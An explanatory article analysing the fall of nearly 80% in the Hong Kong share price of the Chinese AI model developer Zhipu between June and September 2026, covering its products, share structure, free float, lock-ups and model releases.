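# The fall of nearly 80% in Zhipu's share price, June to September 2026

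## Zhipu, its shares and how the fall is measured

On 25 September 2026, shares in Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), fell to about HK$610.50 in Hong Kong. That price valued the company at about HK$300 billion and was almost 80% below the high of HK$2,980 reached on 22 June. On the afternoon of 25 September, in 东方财富网's *智谱创调整新低市值跌回3000亿港元 大模型赛道掀新一轮降价潮* (2026), the reporter 冯轶 connected the low with a price war among model developers in China and the United States. Other possible causes are the end of restrictions on selling, two large issues of new shares, thin margins on a fast-growing business, and US policy. Weighing these causes requires knowing what Zhipu sells and how the stock market values it.

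### The company and its products

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers from the university's computer science department formed the core of the founding team, according to 최, in *중 'AI 호랑이' 쯔푸, H+A주 시총 1조 홍콩달러 돌파*. One of them, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, is chief scientist, and Liu Debing is chairman. Filings and press reports use several names for the company. Its Chinese name is 智谱. Its English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until the summer of 2026 and is now Z.AI Co., Ltd.; the stock has traded as "Z.AI" since 17 July, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026).

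Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers with which analysts most often compare it. The Beijing Municipal Government called it the first listed company anywhere with general-purpose AI models as its core business, in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). On the day of the listing, Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park that counts Zhipu among its member companies, described it as China's largest independent developer of language models (數碼港, 2026). "Independent" here excludes the model teams inside much bigger groups such as Alibaba. The Chinese press also places Zhipu among the "Six Little Tigers", a nickname for the country's leading AI start-ups. MiniMax, its closest listed peer, joined the Hong Kong market at about the same time.

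Zhipu's business was small relative to its share price. 聯合新聞網's *智譜：AI價格戰將擴及全球 「全球大模型第一股」掛牌港股*, citing the prospectus, reported revenue of 57.4 million yuan in 2022 and 312.4 million in 2024. Revenue reached 724 million yuan in 2025.

Zhipu's models are called GLM. For most of its history, the company earned its money by installing them on customers' own machines under one-off licences and projects, which suited customers with strict rules about where their data may go. Its "open platform and API" business then grew from 15.2% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Most of the shift came from growth in platform revenue, which rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million, while all other revenue fell from 162 million to 129 million. Zhipu also says that it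 deliberately cut back its licensing business.

An API is an interface that lets one company's software use another company's model. A customer's program sends text to Zhipu's servers, where a GLM model processes it and returns an answer. Zhipu charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. In late September, GLM-5.3, its most capable model at the time, cost 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, according to Báo Mới's *Vì sao cổ phiếu công ty AI thuộc nhóm “Lục Tiểu Hổ”*. The lighter GLM-5.3-Flash cost a tenth of that.

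If a coding assistant sends 200,000 tokens of a customer's program to GLM-5.3 and gets 10,000 tokens of new code back, the bill is 1.60 yuan for the input and 0.28 for the output, or 1.88 yuan in total. The same job costs about 0.19 yuan on the Flash model. Input that the servers have processed recently and still hold in memory is cheaper (0.23 yuan per million tokens on Flash, against 0.80), which matters for programming because an assistant sends much the same code again and again. The platform's revenue is roughly the number of tokens times the average price of a token, and every token uses computing power that Zhipu has to pay for. A cut in token prices therefore reduces revenue from the platform, which now supplies most of Zhipu's revenue, unless customers use correspondingly more tokens.

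Programmers can also pay monthly for the Coding Plan, a subscription for writing software with GLM models. In January the cheapest version cost 20 yuan a month, which 聯合新聞網 put at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude. By August the plan had four editions, including one for teams. Zhipu's revenue table has no separate line for the plan.

GLM is an open-weight model, which limits what Zhipu can charge for it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of ChatGPT and Claude to themselves, so anyone who wants to use those models has to go through them or a partner. 東洋経済オンライン's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* (2026) explains that anyone may download GLM, examine it, alter it and pass it on. This openness attracts users quickly, but a large customer with its own hardware can run GLM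 without buying tokens from Zhipu, and a rival cloud company can offer the same model at a lower price. Zhipu can still sell convenience, computing capacity and early access to the next version.

### H shares, unlisted shares and free float

Zhipu has both H shares, which are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade in Hong Kong, and unlisted shares, which do not trade on any exchange. The company's monthly filing to the exchange for November 2026, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 263,059,605 H shares and 224,528,485 unlisted shares, so 46% of the total of 487,588,090 are unlisted. This total matches the registered capital of 48,758,809 yuan given in the same document, since each share has a face value of 0.10 yuan.

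H shares and unlisted shares carry the same rights. A draft prospectus that another mainland company filed in 2026 describes the usual arrangement (HKEXnews, 2026). The two rank equally for dividends, which the company pays in Hong Kong dollars on H shares and in yuan on unlisted shares. Holders can convert unlisted shares into H shares one for one, but only after a filing with the Chinese securities regulator and approval from the exchange. A filing that Zhipu made after its offering shows 178,282,205 H shares converted from unlisted shares and 43,032,400 sold to new investors (HKEXnews, 2026).

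Market value is the share price multiplied by all the shares, listed and unlisted. The price comes entirely from trading in H shares. Almost half of Zhipu's market value comes from applying that price to unlisted shares, which nobody has bought or sold at that price. This is defensible because an unlisted share is a claim on the same profits as an H share, but no one can know whether another 224.5 million shares could be sold at anywhere near the same price.

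Some news reports count only the H shares in Zhipu's market value, which causes confusion. At the close on 22 June, when the price was HK$2,410, the H shares were worth HK$533 billion and the whole company HK$1.07 trillion. 최 gave both figures in rounded form, but described the difference as shares traded on the mainland, where Zhipu had no listing. In the same week, 張's *上市不足半年 曾累飆24倍 彭博﹕智譜擬配股抽水數十億美元* put the company's market value at HK$506.8 billion with the share price at HK$2,154. At that price the whole company would have been worth about HK$960 billion, so the lower figure can only refer to the H shares, though it is a little high even for them. Comparing the June value of the H shares with the September value of the whole company would give a fall of only 44%.

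Not all H shares can be traded either. Free float is the part of a company's shares that investors can trade in practice, and Zhipu's was tiny at the June peak. Founders and early investors had agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, until January 2027. Some other holders, mainly large investors who had bought in the offering, could sell from 8 July. Their 25.68 million shares would increase the float by about 148%, according to 曾 (2026), in *智谱冲击3000港元大关 大模型第一股跻身万亿港元市值俱乐部 暴涨时刻将迎首轮压力测试*. That implies a float of about 17.4 million shares before the release, or 3.9% of all the shares then in issue. Subtracting the 25.68 million from the 43.03 million shares sold in the offering gives the same float.

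經濟通's *AI大模型概念股｜智譜新模型上線反應佳股價曾飆四成，仍可追入抑或轉吼MINIMAX？* (2026) gave a lower estimate of the float, 1.81% of the company, on the assumption that the offering had covered only 5.76% of its capital. Zhipu's filing gives the share as 9.65%, so 3.9% is the better figure for the float. Even at 3.9%, the tradable shares were worth about HK$52 billion at HK$2,980 each, and trading in them set the share price of a company valued at HK$1.33 trillion.

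Free float differs from the "public float" in Hong Kong's listing rules, which for Zhipu must be at least 10% of the H shares. Public float depends on who owns the shares, not on whether the owners may sell them yet, so a company can meet the rule comfortably while very little of its stock can be sold.

### The arithmetic of the fall

The figure of 79.5% compares the highest price at which the shares ever traded, HK$2,980, with the low of HK$610.50 on 25 September. Both are intraday prices. The shares reached the high at about 9.45 in the morning, up more than 42% from the previous close, as 曾 reported. They closed that day at HK$2,410, up 15%, according to 聯合新聞網's *「全球大模型第一股」智譜股價 半年漲20倍*. The fall to HK$610.50 is 74.7% from that close, and 71% from the close of the trading day before, which works out at about HK$2,094.

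The choice of starting price matters when looking for causes, because HK$570 of the fall from HK$2,980 had already happened by that afternoon, before any of the events of July, August or September. Few people can have bought at HK$2,980 anyway. The choice of end price makes less difference, because the shares recovered only a little before closing 0.78% down on 25 September. Comparing the two closing prices would give a fall of slightly less than 74.7%.

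Market value fell by less than the price did, because Zhipu had issued new shares in the meantime.

| | Price (HK$) | Shares in issue | Market value (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 8 January | 116.20 | 440,230,190 | 51.2 |
| Highest price, 22 June | 2,980.00 | 445,843,090 | 1,328.6 |
| Close, 22 June | 2,410.00 | 445,843,090 | 1,074.5 |
| Low, 25 September | 610.50 | 487,588,090 | 297.7 |

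Market value fell 77.6%, from HK$1.33 trillion at the highest price in June to HK$298 billion at the September low. The number of shares grew by 9.4% over the same period. Without the new shares, the company would have been worth HK$272 billion at HK$610.50 a share. The fall in the share price is the right measure for someone who held the stock throughout, because they had the same number of shares in September as in June. Market value measures what investors thought the entire company was worth, including the cash that the new shareholders had put in.

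The share count for 25 September needs checking because Zhipu completed the second of its two share sales nine days earlier. The first added 19.78 million H shares on 13 July, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). The second added 21,965,000 on 16 September, the date given in the company's disclosure to the exchange, 智谱's *翌日披露报表* (2026). Its September return, 智谱's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), records a rise in H shares from 241,094,605 to 263,059,605 and no other change that month. Adding the two sales to the 445,843,090 shares in issue in June gives 487,588,090, which exactly matches the November return. The new shares were therefore in issue on the day of the low, and HK$298 billion is the correct total.

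That total excludes shares that Zhipu may issue later. In September the company also sold convertible bonds, which are loans that the lenders may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. As of the November return, bondholders could exchange their bonds for up to 26.4 million shares at HK$892.50 each, but had not yet exchanged any. Awards under the company's share incentive plan covered another 1.2 million shares.

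The fall also looks better or worse depending on when an investor bought. In January Zhipu sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at about HK$51 billion (Baker McKenzie, 2026). An investor who bought at that price and never sold had shares worth 25.6 times the purchase price at the peak on 22 June and 5.3 times at the low on 25 September. An investor who bought in the July share sale at HK$1,588 a share was down 62% by then.

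## January to June 2026: from HK$116.20 to HK$2,980

Zhipu's shares closed their first day of trading at HK$131.50. On 22 June they closed at HK$2,410, more than 18 times as high. In between, they lost almost a quarter of their value on one day in February, and on 12 June they closed 45% below a high reached two weeks earlier. More than half of the total gain, in Hong Kong dollars, came in the five trading days to 22 June.

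| Date | Price (HK$) | Change | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 131.50 (close) | up 13.2% on the offer price | First day of trading |
| 12 February | 402 (close) | up 29% in the day | Release of GLM-5 |
| 13 February | 492 (high) | up about 120% in the week | Dearer Coding Plan |
| 23 February | – | down 22.8% in the day | Apology to subscribers |
| 1 April | – | up as much as 35% in the day | Results for 2025 |
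| 28 or 29 May | 1,993 (high) | 17 times the offer price | No single event |
| 12 June | 1,097 (close) | down 45% from the May high | Lock-up ending soon; technology shares falling |
| 15 June | 1,457 (close) | up 32.8% in the day | GLM-5.2; US order on Anthropic's models |
| 18 June | 2,094 (close) | up 26.1% in the day | GLM-5.2 free to download |
| 22 June | 2,980 (high), 2,410 (close) | up 42%, then 15% | GLM-5.2 second in a coding ranking |

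### The listing and GLM-5

Private investors applied for more than 1,159 times the shares set aside for them in the offering, and the price rose as much as 35% in the grey market, where brokers trade shares informally before a listing, according to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*. The shares opened quietly on the first official day of trading and closed up 13.2%, a smaller gain than newly listed chipmakers had made, as Cha reported in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*. That close valued the company at HK$57.9 billion, according to Wang's *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (2026). The analyst Douglas Kim had estimated that the shares would trade at nearly double the offer price, a level they passed in the second week of February.

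The shares rose in February because of a new model. On 6 February OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to models from many developers, began offering a free, anonymous model called Pony Alpha. It processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, and users soon worked out from its answers that it came from Zhipu. The following week Zhipu released it as GLM-5, a model designed mainly for programming and for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The shares closed at HK$402 on 12 February, up 29% in a day, according to Lv's *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (2026).

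The shares reached HK$492 the next day, up around 120% in a week when the Hang Seng Tech Index of Hong Kong-listed technology companies hardly moved. Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026) listed several reasons. GLM-5 had taken first place among open-weight models on the model-comparison website Artificial Analysis, ahead of a model the start-up Moonshot AI had released weeks earlier. Zhipu had hired advisers for a second listing in Shanghai. It had also raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30%, when investors were used to Chinese developers competing by charging less.

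Over the weekend of 21 and 22 February, Zhipu apologised to subscribers for unclear rules, a slow rollout of GLM-5 and a badly designed upgrade for existing users. Demand for the model exceeded the capacity of the company's servers, as Zhong explained in *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*. Only subscribers to Max, the top plan, had full access. Pro users could face limits at busy times, and Lite users had to wait until after the Chinese New Year for access outside peak hours. Zhipu offered refunds to both groups. Its shares fell 22.76% on Monday 23 February, while the wider Hong Kong market rose.

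The timing suggests that the apology set off the fall, although anyone who had bought before February also had a large profit to take. The apology and the higher price Zhipu charged customers both resulted from demand that exceeded its computing capacity. Investors welcomed the shortage when it let Zhipu charge more, but disliked it once the company had to turn away paying customers.

### The 2025 results and the case for buying

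At the end of March Zhipu published its first annual results as a listed company. Revenue grew 131.9% to 724.3 million yuan, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu issued under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The net loss grew 59.5% to 4.72 billion yuan. The adjusted loss, which leaves out three costs, grew 29.1% to 3.18 billion yuan.

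The biggest of them, 937 million yuan, comes from an accounting rule. Pre-listing investors had the right to have their shares redeemed, and accountants treat such shares as company debt. Any increase in the value of that debt counts as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. These shares became ordinary equity at the listing, so the item should all but disappear from later results. Zhipu also left out 558 million yuan for shares granted to employees and 41 million yuan for listing costs. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to how fast Zhipu was spending money, though it slightly understates the loss because paying employees in shares reduces the other shareholders' stakes.

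Research and development cost 3.18 billion yuan, more than four times revenue. Zhipu ended 2025 with 2.26 billion yuan in cash, and the listing brought in another 4.52 billion before costs. Together these sums would cover about two years of losses at the 2025 rate.

The results also showed that the API platform had the fastest growth but the lowest gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing. Its revenue almost quadrupled to 190 million yuan, and its gross margin rose from 3.3% in 2024 to 18.9%. Installing models on customers' own machines brought in 534 million yuan, but the gross margin on that work fell from 66.0% to 48.8%.

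Both headline figures were worse than analysts' average forecasts of 756 million yuan in revenue and a net loss of 3.76 billion. The shares still rose as much as 35% on 1 April, according to China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b value after AI fever override loss* (2026). Investors seem to have paid more attention to what Zhipu reported about the first months of 2026. It had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025, and demand still exceeded supply. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told reporters that he expected exponential growth in the cloud business and that Zhipu was measuring itself against Anthropic.

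Anthropic had shown that programmers and companies would pay well for a model that writes good code. Investors who expected Zhipu to repeat this could point to its revenue growth. Annual recurring revenue (the latest month's subscription and usage revenue times twelve) had reached about 1.7 billion yuan in March, 60 times the level of a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026). That is about 142 million yuan in one month, three quarters of what the API platform had earned in all of 2025. Huxiu also reported that usage had risen 400% after the 83% price increase.

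The price increases were central to the argument because a company that sells tokens cheaply may lose more money as it grows, whereas one that can charge more has some prospect of a profit. JPMorgan analysts calculated in June that GLM-5.2, the next important model, cost customers about 13% more per token than the version before it. According to figures reported by 經濟通, it also cost 1.2 times as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, 2.5 times as much as MiniMax M3 and 4.9 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because GLM-5.2 was not much larger than its predecessor, the bank expected Zhipu's costs to stay about the same and its margin to widen. The argument depended on GLM remaining better than cheaper models, and the bank advised investors to watch for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1.

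Investors also had few other ways to buy into developers of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed, and a share in Alibaba or Tencent is mostly a share in other businesses. Xiong Wei, who covers Chinese internet companies for the Swiss bank UBS, pointed out that very few developers of large language models were listed anywhere in the world, as Lee reported in *From scarcity to execution*. Xiong thought investors were paying a premium for Zhipu and MiniMax because such companies were scarce, and that their small free floats increased it. The premium would shrink as more developers listed and more shares became tradable.

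### The fall in early June and GLM-5.2

The shares traded at about HK$1,115 in mid-May and reached HK$1,993 at the end of the month, which valued the company at more than HK$880 billion. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) dated this record to Thursday 28 May, but Caixin's later reports put it on the 29th. The price then almost halved, closing at HK$1,097 on 12 June. The lowest close was probably on 10 June. 經濟通 reported seven days of gains totalling 135% up to midday on 22 June, which implies a close of about HK$1,046 on the 10th.

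There was plenty of bad news in those two weeks. Zhipu announced on 1 June that it would apply for the Shanghai listing, in which it hoped to raise 15 billion yuan from new shares. Some investors would be free to sell their Hong Kong shares from 8 July. Technology shares were falling around the world, and SpaceX's upcoming listing was drawing money towards very large offerings. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) lists these events in its chronology.

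MiniMax's shares fell 53% over the same fortnight, more than Zhipu's, so the main causes probably affected both companies. Lee thought the end of the lock-ups was too simple an explanation, because lock-ups expire at almost every newly listed company. He argued that investors had begun to ask how much time and capital the two companies would need before they made money. Zhipu joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June (Caixin, *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩*, 2026). Funds that track the index then had to buy the shares, but the price kept falling.

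The turn came over the following weekend, after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign users on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access to both models. The news reached China on the morning of Saturday 13 June. At 2.19 that afternoon, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and said that advanced AI should not belong to a few or be subject to withdrawal at any time.

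GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large computer program, and Zhipu said it coded as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The new model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, two tests of practical programming, well ahead of GLM-5.1, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Subscribers could use it through the Coding Plan for about a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. In a filing on the Monday, the company added only that it expected the model to increase use of its API (Knowledge Atlas Technology, *自願公告 推出GLM-5.2*, 2026).

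On Monday, 15 June, the shares rose as much as 48% to HK$1,620 and closed at HK$1,457, up 32.8%, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$950 to HK$1,400 and lowered its rating of MiniMax to neutral, according to The Straits Times' *Zhipu shares soar 48% after JPMorgan picks Chinese firm as AI winner*. Bank of America recommended both companies, according to NDTV's *This AI Firm’s Stock Jumped 33% After US Government Restricts Access*.

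Three pieces of news arrived between one close and the next, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the 33% rise. MiniMax, which earned 73% of its revenue abroad, should also have gained from the US order, yet its shares fell as much as 4.8% that day. This suggests that most of Zhipu's rise came from GLM-5.2 and JPMorgan's preference for Zhipu, and that the US order made the new model look more valuable than it would have a week earlier.

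Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 17 June, and its shares closed at HK$2,094 the next day (Stock Analysis, *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*, 2026). By Monday 22 June, after a long weekend, GLM-5.2 was second on Code Arena, which ranks models through blind comparisons of their work on web pages. Only Fable 5 was ahead, and programmers outside the United States could not use it.

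Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had estimated on X that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). Musk conceded that this might be true of benchmarks, but said Anthropic was right to focus on practical usefulness, which benchmarks don't measure and customers pay for. The shares reached HK$2,980 that morning.

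### Doubts before the peak

On the day of the listing, Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, warned that there was a bubble and said he did not expect Zhipu or MiniMax to make a profit "any time soon". He said in Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* that computing would first have to become much cheaper and demand much larger.

By June the argument was mostly about the comparison with Anthropic. Bloomberg analysts wrote that such comparisons "don't stand up to scrutiny" because Anthropic had far more money to spend, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies called GLM-5.2 a milestone for Chinese AI and ranked it third in the world on one index of model ability, but still thought the shares far too expensive. It expected Washington to lift the order on Fable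 5 before long, and saw little extra revenue for Zhipu in the meantime because customers could choose among several other open models. It also doubted that Zhipu could keep its lead without more advanced chips. The order was lifted soon afterwards, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

JPMorgan remained one of the most optimistic brokers covering Zhipu, but the share price kept rising above its targets. In February the shares passed the bank's target of HK$400 within days. They closed above its HK$1,400 target on the day the bank published it. On 22 June the bank raised its target to HK$1,800, which was 14% below the previous close. At HK$2,980, the shares were two thirds above that target.

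JPMorgan set its HK$1,800 target by taking 30 times the earnings it expected in 2030 and discounting the result, because money due in several years is worth less than money today, according to CNFOL's *小摩：重申智谱(02513)“增持”评级 目标价上调至1800港元* (2026). At HK$1,800 a share, Zhipu was worth about HK$800 billion. Even without the discount, that value at 30 times earnings requires a yearly profit of about HK$27 billion, more than 30 times the company's revenue in 2025. The bank expected adjusted losses of about 3.75 billion yuan in 2026 and 3.49 billion in 2027, and a first profit of 1.29 billion in 2028. When a valuation depends so heavily on one distant year, a small change in the expected growth rate makes a large difference to the price.

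### How a small free float magnifies price moves

When investors disagree this much, the price may mainly reflect the opinions of the most optimistic rather than the average opinion. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, a 1977 article by the economist Edward Miller, explains why. Investors who think a share is overpriced can refuse to buy it, but if they do not own it they have nothing to sell. To act on their opinion they have to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a lower price if they are right. Where short selling is difficult, their opinion has less effect on the price.

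Suppose ten investors value a share at HK$100, HK$200 and so on up to HK$1,000, and each has money for one share. If five shares are for sale, the five most optimistic investors buy them at a price between HK$500 and HK$600, close to the average valuation of HK$550. If a lock-up leaves only one share for sale, the most optimistic investor buys it for between HK$900 and HK$1,000. The price has risen by more than half, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. If a pessimist then sells short, by borrowing that share and selling it to another investor, two investors own a share and the price falls to between HK$800 and HK$900, just as it would if a second share had been put up for sale.

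Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong added the effect of time in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006). In their model, investors know that opinions will change. Someone who thinks a share is worth HK$900 may therefore pay HK$950, hoping to sell it next month to someone even more optimistic. The smaller the float, the more this hope adds to the price, and the higher the turnover and volatility. The model also predicts that the price will fall when a lock-up ends.

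*DotCom Mania* (2003), by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, looked for such effects in American internet shares, which had gained more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000 and lost it all by the end of that year. The paper first showed that internet shares were harder to sell short than other shares. It then used data on large trades and on who owned the shares to connect differences of opinion with prices. Its last test treated the end of a lock-up as the moment when pessimists gain influence, since more shares become available to sell and borrow. Over the long run after lock-ups ended, internet shares did worse than comparable investments by as much as 33% on average. The paper linked the crash of 2000 to the unusually large number of lock-ups that ended around that time.

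The economists Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz disputed this explanation in *Options and the Bubble* (2006). They pointed out that investors in 2000 could bet against many internet companies cheaply with options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. They also found almost no difference between actual share prices and those implied by options, though they would have expected one if limits on short selling had been holding prices up.

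The dispute matters less for Zhipu, because pessimists had hardly any options to use. Yu and Vishnoi report in *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July* that since late April banks had issued at least 26 Zhipu call warrants, which gain when the share price rises, but very few put warrants, which gain when it falls. Borrowing the shares cost about 27% of their value a year, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, easily traded share.

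An investor who sold 100 borrowed shares at HK$1,115 in mid-May would have received HK$111,500 and paid about HK$2,500 a month in fees. After a year of fees, the trade would have broken even only if the price had fallen to about HK$814. The price first rose to HK$2,980, at which point the investor would have been losing more than HK$186,000, enough for most brokers to demand more money or close the trade. The shares were far below HK$814 by late September, but many people who expected this could not have afforded to wait for it.

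Short sellers were therefore rare. stheadline's *MiniMax及智谱自由流通股比例仅半成 禁售期7月届满「空军」恐出动* (2026) put their positions at under 4% of Zhipu's tradable shares. Yu and Vishnoi wrote 4% of all shares, but that would have been slightly more than the whole free float. The lower figure also fits the record that short positions reached in August, after the first lock-up had ended, which was still only 6% of the free float, according to NDTV Profit's *Record Short Bets Hit China's AI Model Duo On Fierce Competition*.

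### Zhipu's float and turnover in June

A small float also increases the effect of each order on the price. When Zhipu announced the share allocation on 7 January, it warned that even small trades might move the price sharply because a few shareholders held most of the stock.

On 18 June investors traded 4.92 million Zhipu shares for HK$9.3 billion, 經濟通 reported. The free float was about 17.4 million shares, so 28% of it changed hands that day. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong would predict such rapid trading in a stock with a small float.

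Suppose a fund had wanted to invest HK$1 billion that morning. At the previous close of HK$1,660, that would have bought about 600,000 shares, which is 0.14% of the company but 3.5% of the free float. Holders of the float had mostly bought because they expected the price to rise, so the fund would have had to keep raising its bid to persuade enough of them to sell. Each raise would have increased the value of everyone else's shares too. The price rose by HK$434 that day. Across all 445.8 million shares, that added HK$193 billion to Zhipu's market value, about 21 times the value of the shares traded.

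Mainland Chinese investors bought on this scale after 8 June, when Zhipu joined Stock Connect, the system through which they buy shares in Hong Kong. In the next two weeks, they bought over HK$5 billion more of its shares than they sold, according to ifeng's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026). At an average price of HK$1,500, this would be about 3.3 million shares, or 19% of the free float.

ifeng also described a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back and so pushes the price up further. This can have played only a small part. If short positions were still below 4% of the float, they came to fewer than 700,000 shares, about a seventh of the volume on 18 June alone.

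The effect was just as strong when the price fell. On 22 June the price dropped from HK$2,980 at about 9.45 to HK$2,458 at midday, which cut Zhipu's market value by HK$233 billion. Investors traded HK$8.1 billion of shares that morning. Many of those trades took place while the price was still rising, so the selling that caused the fall amounted to less than that.

But the size of the float cannot explain when the price rose, because it stayed about the same from February to June while the shares doubled, fell by a quarter, multiplied again, almost halved and then more than doubled. Each time, news had to change people's opinions first. A small float was also not enough to produce a boom. Only 5% of MiniMax's shares were freely tradable, and borrowing them cost 39% a year, more than borrowing Zhipu's. Yet MiniMax closed at HK$616.50 on 22 June, less than half its March high of HK$1,330. It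 had raised the price of its new M3 model and then cut it by 50% a week later, while Zhipu was still charging more.

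## July 2026: the first lock-up ends, Zhipu sells new shares and Moonshot releases Kimi K3

On 7 July Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,610, a third below their 22 June close and 46% below that day's high. They rose 26% over the next two trading days, as investors holding HK$41 billion of the shares became free to sell and Zhipu announced a large sale of new shares. By 20 July the price had more than halved.

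| Date | Price (HK$) | Change in the day | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 1,610 (close) | – | Last day of the cornerstone lock-up |
| 8 July | 1,825 (close) | up 13.4% | Cornerstone investors free to sell |
| 9 July | 2,222 (high), 2,032 (close) | up 11.3% | Sale of new shares at HK$1,588 |
| 16 July | 1,548 (close) | – | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 17 July | 1,107 (close) | down 28.5% | Reaction to K3; technology shares falling |
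| 20 July | 937 (low), 972 (later in the day) | down 12.2% at HK$972 | Alibaba and DeepSeek models; Moonshot's listing plan |

### The end of the first lock-up

A lock-up stops larger holders from selling as soon as trading begins, which reassures people who buy in the offering. In Hong Kong its length depends on who holds the shares. Cornerstone investors, who receive a guaranteed allotment in the offering, must keep their shares for six months. The exchange kept that period when it revised its rules in 2025, according to Charltons' *HKEX Listing Rule Changes Effective 4 August 2025* (2025). Mainland law sets twelve months for shares that existed before the listing, so Zhipu's founders and early investors could not sell until January 2027. Zhipu itself could not issue new shares, or agree to issue any, for six months after trading began. HKEX (2009) explained this rule as a way to protect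 the public from dilution so soon after a listing.

Zhipu's cornerstone investors held 25.68 million shares, which they had bought for HK$3.0 billion in January and which were worth HK$41.3 billion at HK$1,610 each. 孙 (2026), in *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*, dated the end of the lock-up to 7 July and put the holding at 5.83% of the company. Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) gave 8 July and 5.76%. The dates differ because 7 July was the last day of the lock-up and 8 July was the first day the investors could sell. The higher percentage leaves out 5.6 million extra shares that Zhipu issued in February, when the banks running the offering used an option to enlarge it. Caixin's estimate that the number of tradable shares grew to 3.2 times its earlier level seems to leave them out as well. With them included, the number grew from 17.4 million to 43.0 million, about 2.5 times its earlier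 level.

Investors had known the date since January, and in theory a known date should not move the price when it arrives. If they expect a fall of 10% on 8 July, owners who mean to sell will do so on the 7th. Others foresee that and sell on the 6th, and so on back to the day when the fall first looked likely. Buyers have the same reason to wait. Some of the fall may still come late, because nobody knows how much holders will sell once their lock-up ends. Selling Zhipu short was also so expensive that pessimists could not easily bring the fall forward. *Short-sales Constraints and Aftermarket IPO Pricing* treats this difficulty as a reason newly listed shares tend to do badly, especially around the end of lock-ups.

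The end of a lock-up usually has only a small immediate effect on the share price. Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, examined 1,948 lock-ups at American companies, most lasting about 180 days. Over the three days around the end of a lock-up, the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's gain or loss that movements in the wider market do not explain, averaged −1.5%. Average trading volume rose by 40% and stayed at the higher level. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital, because venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders. Field and Hanka tested several explanations for the price fall and found only limited support for them.

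A 1.5% fall from HK$1,610 is HK$24, which would be hard to distinguish from Zhipu's usual daily moves. The American lock-ups also covered insiders, whereas Zhipu's insiders and venture investors could not sell in July. Their 178 million H shares, about seven times as many as the cornerstone investors held, are closer to what Field and Hanka studied.

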